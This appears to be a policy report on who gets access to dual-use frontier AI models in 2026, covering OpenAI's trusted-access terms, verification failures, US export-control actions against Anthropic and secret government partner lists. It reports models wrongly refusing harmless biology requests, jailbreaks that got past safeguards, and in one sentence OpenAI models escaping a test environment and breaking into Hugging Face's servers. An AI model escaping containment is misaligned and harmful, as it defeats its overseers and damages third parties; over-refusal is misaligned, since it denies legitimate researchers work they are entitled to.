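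Organisations accept the participant terms in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application page. An applicant guarantees that its answers are true and must tell OpenAI if they change. It may give access only to its own staff who need it. It must report suspected misuse immediately and can't share or sell access without written consent.

The terms allow malware analysis, vulnerability research and authorised testing. Forbidden uses include breaking into systems without permission, stealing passwords, taking data out of a network and helping sanctioned organisations. Government users may do only defensive work for an approved mission, so an intelligence agency could not use its access to hack a foreign ministry.

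OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can also ask for more documents or add conditions. If anyone uses an organisation's credentials in a way that breaks the terms, the organisation must pay for third parties' damages claims, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Read literally, the terms could cover use by someone who stole the credentials. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a security firm with five employees.

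The rules are also awkward for firms that test other companies' systems. OpenAI lets users test a system they don't own if they have explicit permission, but its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* restricts organisations to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are what penetration-testing firms sell. OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme.

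OpenAI continues to monitor approved users. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data generally have to set up a separate form of safety processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, so a Red user can still get a refusal. OpenAI also encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them.

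An automated system may flag the account of someone outside the programme. OpenAI can then make the model more cautious, suggest that the person apply for trusted access, or close the account. OpenAI calls such enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and accepts that it will affect some valuable defensive work. Trusted access is therefore also a remedy for the denylist's false positives, but only for people who are admitted.

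### Wrongful refusals and missing figures

OpenAI has not published how many users it has admitted, how many applicants it refuses, how many users it has wrongly removed or how long applicants typically wait. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can estimate the programme's false-positive rate. The figures OpenAI gave in April, thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, described its planned expansion. On waiting times, it says only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on its review.

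Applicants whom OpenAI refuses by mistake have little recourse under its published rules. In August OpenAI told applicants that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November it allowed another attempt if the verification system offered one, but support staff still could not overrule a decision or give details of the checks behind it. By contrast, OpenAI invites appeals under its general usage policy.

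By August OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but the users had to apply again, with no promise of approval. OpenAI did not say how many users were affected, or whether the fault had given access to people who should have failed verification or caused OpenAI to remove people who should have kept their access.

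Some users described the consequences on OpenAI's community forum. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* is from a user who had used Blue for more than a month before losing it to the fault. They reapplied as instructed, and the system found them ineligible. Support staff confirmed the original error but said they could not restore the earlier approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user reported losing access a day after getting it.

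*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a third user, a member since April, whose work address did not qualify for the new account security. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, which then failed verification. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi describes being a certified bug bounty hunter whose identity check kept failing and restarting.

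These accounts are one-sided, and people who got access easily have little reason to post. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some refusals. But the accounts illustrate why complaints can't correct an allowlist if the staff who answer them can't change the decision.

### Access to biological help

OpenAI's models also refuse some biology requests that honest scientists make. OpenAI says its monitoring system restricts help with, for example, troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin.

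Astra is more cautious here than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both models on requests it thought a model should refuse and on harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also failed to allow 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's own test, which looked only at the model's trained behaviour, found a smaller rise for harmless requests, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Test questions differ from a laboratory's daily questions, so these are not rates for real users, but both tests suggest that the extra protection blocks more requests from honest users.

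OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for biology research that gives approved organisations more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The models still block help with weapons and other acute risks. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. Institutions request an application form from their OpenAI account representative.

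The life-science programme is much closer to a list of names than the cyber programme is. It has no counterpart to Daybreak Blue for individuals, and a scientist whose employer is not a customer can't start an application. OpenAI calls its approach conservative and admits that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It has a reasonable case for being stricter with biology, because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, whereas a software company can repair a flaw within days of an attack. Institutions also have safety committees and laboratories that someone can inspect.

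Strict access controls can take other forms. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative published a framework for access to biological AI tools that covers the tools' risk levels, criteria for legitimate users and methods of verification. Separating these three is useful because an applicant may do well on one and badly on another.

One hypothetical applicant is a microbiologist who has left a university and now works in a community laboratory. She studies viruses that infect only bacteria and hopes to use them against drug-resistant infections. She wants a model's help to grow the viruses more efficiently.

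The risk depends partly on the tool. A program that only sorts bacterial viruses into families could hardly help anyone hurt people, so there would be little reason to vet her for it. A general model is harder to judge, because if it can improve her method, it may also be able to improve a method for growing a dangerous virus. An operator could reduce the risk by approving her only for work on bacterial viruses, which would put both the user and the use on the allowlist.

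Whether she counts as a legitimate user depends on the criteria. She has training, published papers and a sensible purpose. She has a good chance if the criteria are based on these things and a safe place to work, but she fails if she must hold a current post at a recognised institution, however harmless her project is.

A reviewer could verify her claims with some effort. She can show a passport, and the reviewer can match her name to her research papers. Someone responsible for safety at the community laboratory could confirm what she does there, much as IBBIS asks a DNA customer's biosafety officer to sign a form. A former colleague could vouch for her. Under OpenAI's programme, however, no reviewer would see this evidence, because she has no service agreement or account representative.

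### What vetting can establish

OpenAI uses a company called Persona to verify individuals who want cyber access. The process includes a government ID check and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona also verifies businesses. These checks are good evidence that a person or company exists and is the one applying, but much weaker evidence of what the applicant will do. A government that wants access for its hackers can give them real passports and register a real company.

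A modest check can cut the share of attackers among approved users by about two-thirds, as an example with invented numbers shows. If all 50,000 legitimate security users and 100 attackers from the example at the start of this report apply, about one applicant in 500 is an attacker. If the check then approves 90% of the legitimate users but only 30% of the attackers, because many attackers are unwilling to show a passport, 30 of the 45,030 people approved are attackers, or about one in 1,500.

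Now suppose each person asks for one exploit, and the model completes 5% of requests under its standard safeguards and 90% for approved users, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test.

| Invented case | Exploits for legitimate users | Exploits for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards for everyone | 2,500 | 5 |
| Relaxed safeguards for approved users | 40,750 | About 30 |

The programme gives defenders about 16 times as many exploits as before for testing their systems. The check rejects most attackers, but the looser safeguards give those who pass so many more exploits that attackers as a whole get about six times as many as before. The programme is worthwhile if an exploit does less than about 1,500 times as much harm when an attacker uses it as it does good when a defender uses it. That seems plausible for demonstrations of known flaws in ordinary software but is much less certain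 for attacks on power stations, which supports OpenAI's decision to require further checks for its strongest models.

The calculation leaves out what happens after approval. OpenAI can monitor approved users and link their activity to a real name, so an attacker risks prosecution as well as a closed account. Verified identity also makes a ban harder to evade, because someone whose passport OpenAI has rejected can't simply switch to another account the way Alibaba allegedly did with Claude. Behaviour is better evidence of intent than a passport, but OpenAI can observe it only after the model has begun to help.

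Vetting also can't confirm that a user has permission for a particular attack. OpenAI approves an organisation and its general plans, then relies on the organisation's promise that, for example, a hospital has agreed to have its network tested. OpenAI does not expect the programme to prevent all misuse and presents it as one protection among several.

### Independent and foreign researchers

Large organisations go through more checks than individuals. They must complete the business verification, pass OpenAI's suitability review and, for Red, set up central login controls. But they have administrators and lawyers to do this, and an account team at OpenAI to contact when something goes wrong. One application covers all their approved staff. An independent researcher handles the whole process alone and gets access to less.

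Small technical rules can cause trouble for individuals. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't meet the hardware requirement, and OpenAI doesn't accept certain models of security key. Someone who loses access by turning off the required account security must verify their identity again, and OpenAI may refuse them the second time. Most of these rules protect against stolen accounts, but a person can fail them without being any more dangerous than someone who passes.

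Researchers in some countries can't apply. OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in every region and that it can't approve people in the excluded regions under its current requirements. It is also adding restrictions for jurisdictions it considers high-risk. Sanctions and the danger of state hackers explain some of these limits. Yet hospitals in excluded countries run much of the same software as hospitals elsewhere, and local researchers may be the only people who look for flaws in systems written for those countries.

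Open-source maintainers have a related complaint. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) calls the restriction a practical response to a dual-use model but points out that it favours companies that can afford the compliance work. Those companies depend on free software whose independent maintainers have no such budgets. These maintainers may receive reports of flaws that a company found with GPT-6 Cyber but be unable to use the model to check the reports or fix the flaws.

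OpenAI has tried to reach these people in other ways. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical help. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes letting security firms build OpenAI's models into their own products and services. A small hospital could then benefit without applying for anything, although it would have to buy from one of OpenAI's partners. The subsidy helps defenders who qualify but can't afford the price. A freelancer whose passport check keeps failing would benefit more from a reviewer who can correct the result.

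## The US government's choice of users in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most dangerous models. That month the US government asked to help choose, then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and then approved short lists of customers for the newest ones. It did this without a new law. By November it had not published its rules or the names of the approved organisations.

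### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process, which the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out in three parts:

1. Officials run a classified test of a model's cyber skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
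2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will have early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in a client note, *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days. The cut was a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. The firm also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

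The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House said in a post quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the government had been vague about which models it would examine. A&O Shearman thought joining might be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny from national security officials.

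The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing tended to leave out defenders like these, because Anthropic chose organisations by how many people a single attack on them could affect. A government list could have included them. But the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital that officials overlooked could not use it to demand a place on the list.

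### A ban on foreigners that stopped everyone

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, and the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

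The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI records. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, but an administration official gave one in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Amazon's report of a jailbreak, described earlier, had alarmed the administration. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, and when that failed they turned to export controls. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

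That is a serious argument. Anthropic itself had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could repair their software first. If government networks had serious unrepaired flaws, a delay of a few weeks might have been justified.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

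As written, the order was mainly a denylist by nationality. Americans at home could keep using the models, but foreigners anywhere could not unless Commerce granted a licence. To apply the denylist, Anthropic had to know which customers were foreign. The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

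A payment card or an internet address may show which country someone is in, but not whether an engineer in Ohio is an American or a Canadian on a work visa. A business customer may have thousands of employees whose passports the developer has never seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a model, half of them are foreign, and a hurried check identifies 99% of the foreigners. The other 500,000 foreigners would still have access, and each could put the developer in breach of the order.

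Letting in any barred user could breach the order, so Anthropic had to refuse everyone whose nationality it had not verified. This turned the denylist into an allowlist, which was empty because Anthropic had no list of verified Americans ready that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks for users. Such checks would make a future order easier to apply, but everyone would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

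Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one can, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, but those services can recruit an American or buy a stolen account.

Only Commerce seems to have examined these problems before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, several departments have to vote before the government adds even one Chinese company to the Entity List. A faster procedure is reasonable in an emergency, but review by other agencies would be more useful for a wider ban.

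### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often sent such letters about semiconductor shipments to particular buyers in China, and public rules often follow. A letter covering all foreigners was unprecedented.

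Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

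The second provision is a poor basis for a worldwide ban because it does not explain why, for example, a nurse in Norway needs a licence. The letter also did not identify the military intelligence use. Mayer Brown still thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to BIS's claim about the risk.

Commerce also had to show that using a model counts as an export. Someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this matters because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one.

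Earlier official opinions also count against Commerce. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. Chinese companies that rented American chips abroad relied on the same reasoning. In June 2026 a bill to give BIS power over remote access was before Congress, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS did not already have that power.

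Commerce might answer that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy its abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release of technology.

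This seems to be the right reading of the rules, but it does not solve the security problem. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and others suggest that distillation is already happening. Congress could decide that copying on this scale needs its own rule.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would fit a ban on certain answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 fell under an exception for software that is already widely available.

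Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some sanctions. Commerce lifted the order a week later. That probably left the court with nothing to block, and it leaves Commerce free to apply the same legal theory to another model.

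On 18 June, a group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department that the action, though it concerned one company, raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Two lists of approved customers

On 26 June Lutnick replaced nationality with a list of names as the basis for access, at least for Mythos 5. A second letter exempted organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026),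 the list included major US firms and government agencies.

The new list was much easier to apply because Anthropic only had to recognise an organisation, which already knew its staff. Commerce evidently did not consider foreign nationality dangerous in itself. The Canadian engineer in Ohio could use Mythos 5 again if they worked for a company on the list.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
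|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Organisations that Anthropic had approved | Everyone |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Organisations on Commerce's list | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved organisations | Everyone |

For a few days, therefore, only the model without cyber classifiers was available, and not the one with them. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than classifiers, especially after the jailbreak, though it looks backwards if we compare only the models. But it meant that a small company writing ordinary software had to wait longer than a bank testing exploits.

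OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from notifying the government to giving it a veto.

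OpenAI complied without a public order from Commerce. It said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and that the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but it acknowledged that combining Sol with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It also said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman, its chief executive, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier, and OpenAI's main competitor had just lost two products in one evening, so OpenAI's compliance was arguably not voluntary.

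Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing users company by company. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Her objection would apply even if officials had chosen every user well, because a company they left out had no rule to cite.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks in Fable 5 that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not share. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis" for the action. Stamos works for an AI security company and cannot speak for a whole industry. But weaker models reproduced the findings in Anthropic's later tests, which supports him on the particular jailbreak. The tests don't settle the official's broader worry about whether government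 networks were ready for a model like Mythos 5.

The investor David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the alarm. Sacks said Amodei had told officials in April that Mythos was a cyber weapon, and conceded that there was some truth in the claim. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous for the public, so it should have expected the government to take an interest.

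Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security noted this speculation and said Commerce could end it by explaining the threat publicly. The restrictions on Sol are some evidence against the suspicion, since officials put similar pressure on OpenAI two weeks later. But OpenAI negotiated before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using.

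Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as the reason, including a commitment to look for security problems proactively, according to DW. The official had described a different condition to Axios on 12 June, saying the models would have to wait until the government had strengthened its own defences. The government has not said whether it did so in those 18 days.

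Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown achieved less than officials had hoped, though the officials may not have had the test results on 12 June.

### Gold Eagle and control of the partner lists

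On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had requested. Powerful models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may scan the same software without knowing it. Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent duplicate scans, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. The clearinghouse could help with the backlog that overwhelmed open-source maintainers during Glasswing. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish their terms.

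The programme depends on companies sharing information about their weaknesses. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they do, but its protections are temporary and lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. At the launch, a senior official said that without an extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

Three days later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Gold Eagle would also give the White House control over who could use new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* recounts the report. Anthropic's list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

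The denial doesn't quite contradict the report, because a government could leave a company free to release a model to the public and still insist on approving the partners who get it early. CNBC's account also has some documentary support. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that in October the government described 28 of its records as messages telling AI companies which trusted partners it had "cleared" for access to a model before release. The messages date from 25 June, the day before the two limited releases, to 17 September, an average of one every three days.

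The government's description also suggests that the companies submit confidential lists of customers to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, which sends back the names of those it has cleared. Each company therefore makes the first selection, and officials may never consider a customer it doesn't propose. We don't know how often officials have removed a name, or what would happen to a company that gave an uncleared customer access.

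Sacks disliked this direction. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and it matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. An approval system can still be worthwhile if foreign models are only slightly behind, since a few weeks may be enough to fix the most important software. It becomes harder to justify as the delay it causes approaches the length of the American lead.

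### A framework that only participants could read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August, the deadline in the June order. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that ONCD had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits. The companies the framework would apply to therefore helped to write it. They know the technology best, but they also compete with smaller developers that had no such opportunity.

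The White House went through the finished text with invited companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes the contents, based on accounts from several people briefed on the meetings. The text covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the government's 30 days, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Those rules address a leak like the one from Anthropic's contractor in April.

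A vague definition is harder to design around than the thresholds for AI chips. Nvidia knew the exact limits and designed the A800 and H20 to fall below them. An AI developer cannot easily do this with a classified benchmark. Officials can also include a new kind of model without amending a published rule. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, so the largest companies may learn roughly where the threshold is while a new competitor has to guess. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models or partners were included.

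The framework exempts open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. The exemption also has a practical reason, because a list of approved users cannot restrict access to a model that anyone can download.

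But the government could still review an American open model before its release, when a review would be most useful because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Under the framework, a developer faces a review if it keeps its model closed and monitors its customers, but not if it gives the same abilities to everyone. Open models are still behind the best closed ones, so few developers can exploit this gap today. The gap will matter more if an American company releases its strongest model openly.

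It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute, which found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, might lose the chance to test some American models before release.

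By September companies wanted to join the list but did not know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". OpenAI's applicants, by contrast, can read the requirements and submit a form. In June the law firm A&O Shearman had advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. Unlike a large bank, a volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably can't hire a law firm to do that.

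Wrongful refusals are therefore almost impossible to count. An organisation that never applied because there was no public way to do so does not appear in refusal figures, and it may not know that its competitors have the model.

### The dispute over the records

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute.

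Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It argued that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that companies left off the list cannot find out why. It also cited a safety incident from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside researchers published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but those researchers could not tell whether the government's review tests for such behaviour.

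The government first responded in mid-September with 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October ONCD replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and the 28 messages about partners. ONCD did not describe any of the records as containing Gold Eagle's terms.

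The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement to reporters in August that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" something to everyone. The June order makes the benchmark classified but does not say that the framework is classified. Officials may have classified the framework's text later, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. The only record the government identified on the legal authority was a draft executive order from 24 May, which it withheld as privileged.

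The government also relied on commercial confidentiality to withhold the partners' names, because they come from the AI companies' customer lists. That is a fair reason, and so is the risk of stolen accounts, as with Glasswing's partners. Neither reason justifies withholding the criteria for choosing partners, the number approved or the way to apply. The select agent programme, which covers anthrax and smallpox, still publishes its rules, the number of laboratories it has registered and the number of people it has refused. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep its AI records secret.

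## Who should set the lists

Between April and July 2026, control over who could use Anthropic's strongest models passed from the company to the Commerce Department and then, according to CNBC, to a process that the company shared with the White House. Congress and independent experts had no say. Companies, the executive branch, Congress and independent experts all have a reasonable claim to write such lists, and people who distrust one of them usually want another to make the final decision.

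### Developers

Developers know the most about their own models. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that only the companies building the most advanced models can see what those models can do. Developers can also change a list quickly. Anthropic changed what its Fable models block in July, September and November 2026, while the US government took more than 14 months to replace one policy on pathogen research.

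The main objection to developers setting the lists is that they make money from the people they admit. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a group of campaign organisations said that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety." In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, compares AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He considers that a failure.

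The profit motive doesn't always make a developer lax. Anthropic annoyed paying customers with Fable 5's wide safety margin, and it gave up revenue when it barred Chinese-owned companies. But outsiders can't tell which of a developer's decisions are about safety and which are about business, and a developer can change its mind when a competitor takes its customers.

The rules Anthropic wants Congress to pass have drawn the same suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises a draft that Politico obtained in October. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce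 Department would look for such risks, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that it reads as though the company's business interests had won. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. It also had a good reason to want a high threshold after Commerce's June order, which followed a jailbreak that would almost certainly not have met the draft's threshold. The draft's use of the word "imminent" is harder to defend, because a model that helps someone with the first months of work on a biological weapon is dangerous well before an attack is close.

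### The executive

Officials know things about attackers that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know that a start-up which passed OpenAI's identity checks works for a foreign government. Officials can also compare models from competing companies in classified tests, and they can act within a day.

Nguyen thinks developers and officials correct each other's mistakes. Developers "see existential risk in every corner" but lack the national security experience to judge which risks officials can act on. Officials lack the technical knowledge to tell a new danger from a familiar one. This is a good argument for sharing information, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the two disagree.

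One worry about the executive is that nobody checks its work. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. Staffing is another problem. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's colleague, noted that the government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially over the previous year and a half.

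Officials can also use access to reward or punish companies. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) estimated in August that about 100 organisations had approved access, and called the arrangement "industrial policy without accountability". A bank that gets a model months before its competitors has received something valuable from the government. Developers are vulnerable too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that without a common standard each developer has to bargain with Washington alone.

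Members of Congress from both parties have asked for the rules. In June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Department to request its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) and asked which officials decide on customer access (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Officials had begun to approve customers two months earlier.

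### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a developer and the executive branch both claim the right to write a list. It began with a denylist of two uses. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

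In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Hegseth's phrase still limits the military, but it makes the law the only denylist. The best argument for this is that voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but can't remove a supplier. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, officers would have to work out which products they could use for which tasks, and a company might dispute their interpretation of its rules during an operation.

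Anthropic's supporters can answer that a seller is normally free to refuse work it considers wrong, and that the Pentagon was free to buy another model. They can also point out that the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. If an agency can lawfully buy location records, for example, a model could combine millions of them into profiles that no team of analysts would have time to compile. The executive also often decides, sometimes in secret, whether its own conduct is lawful.

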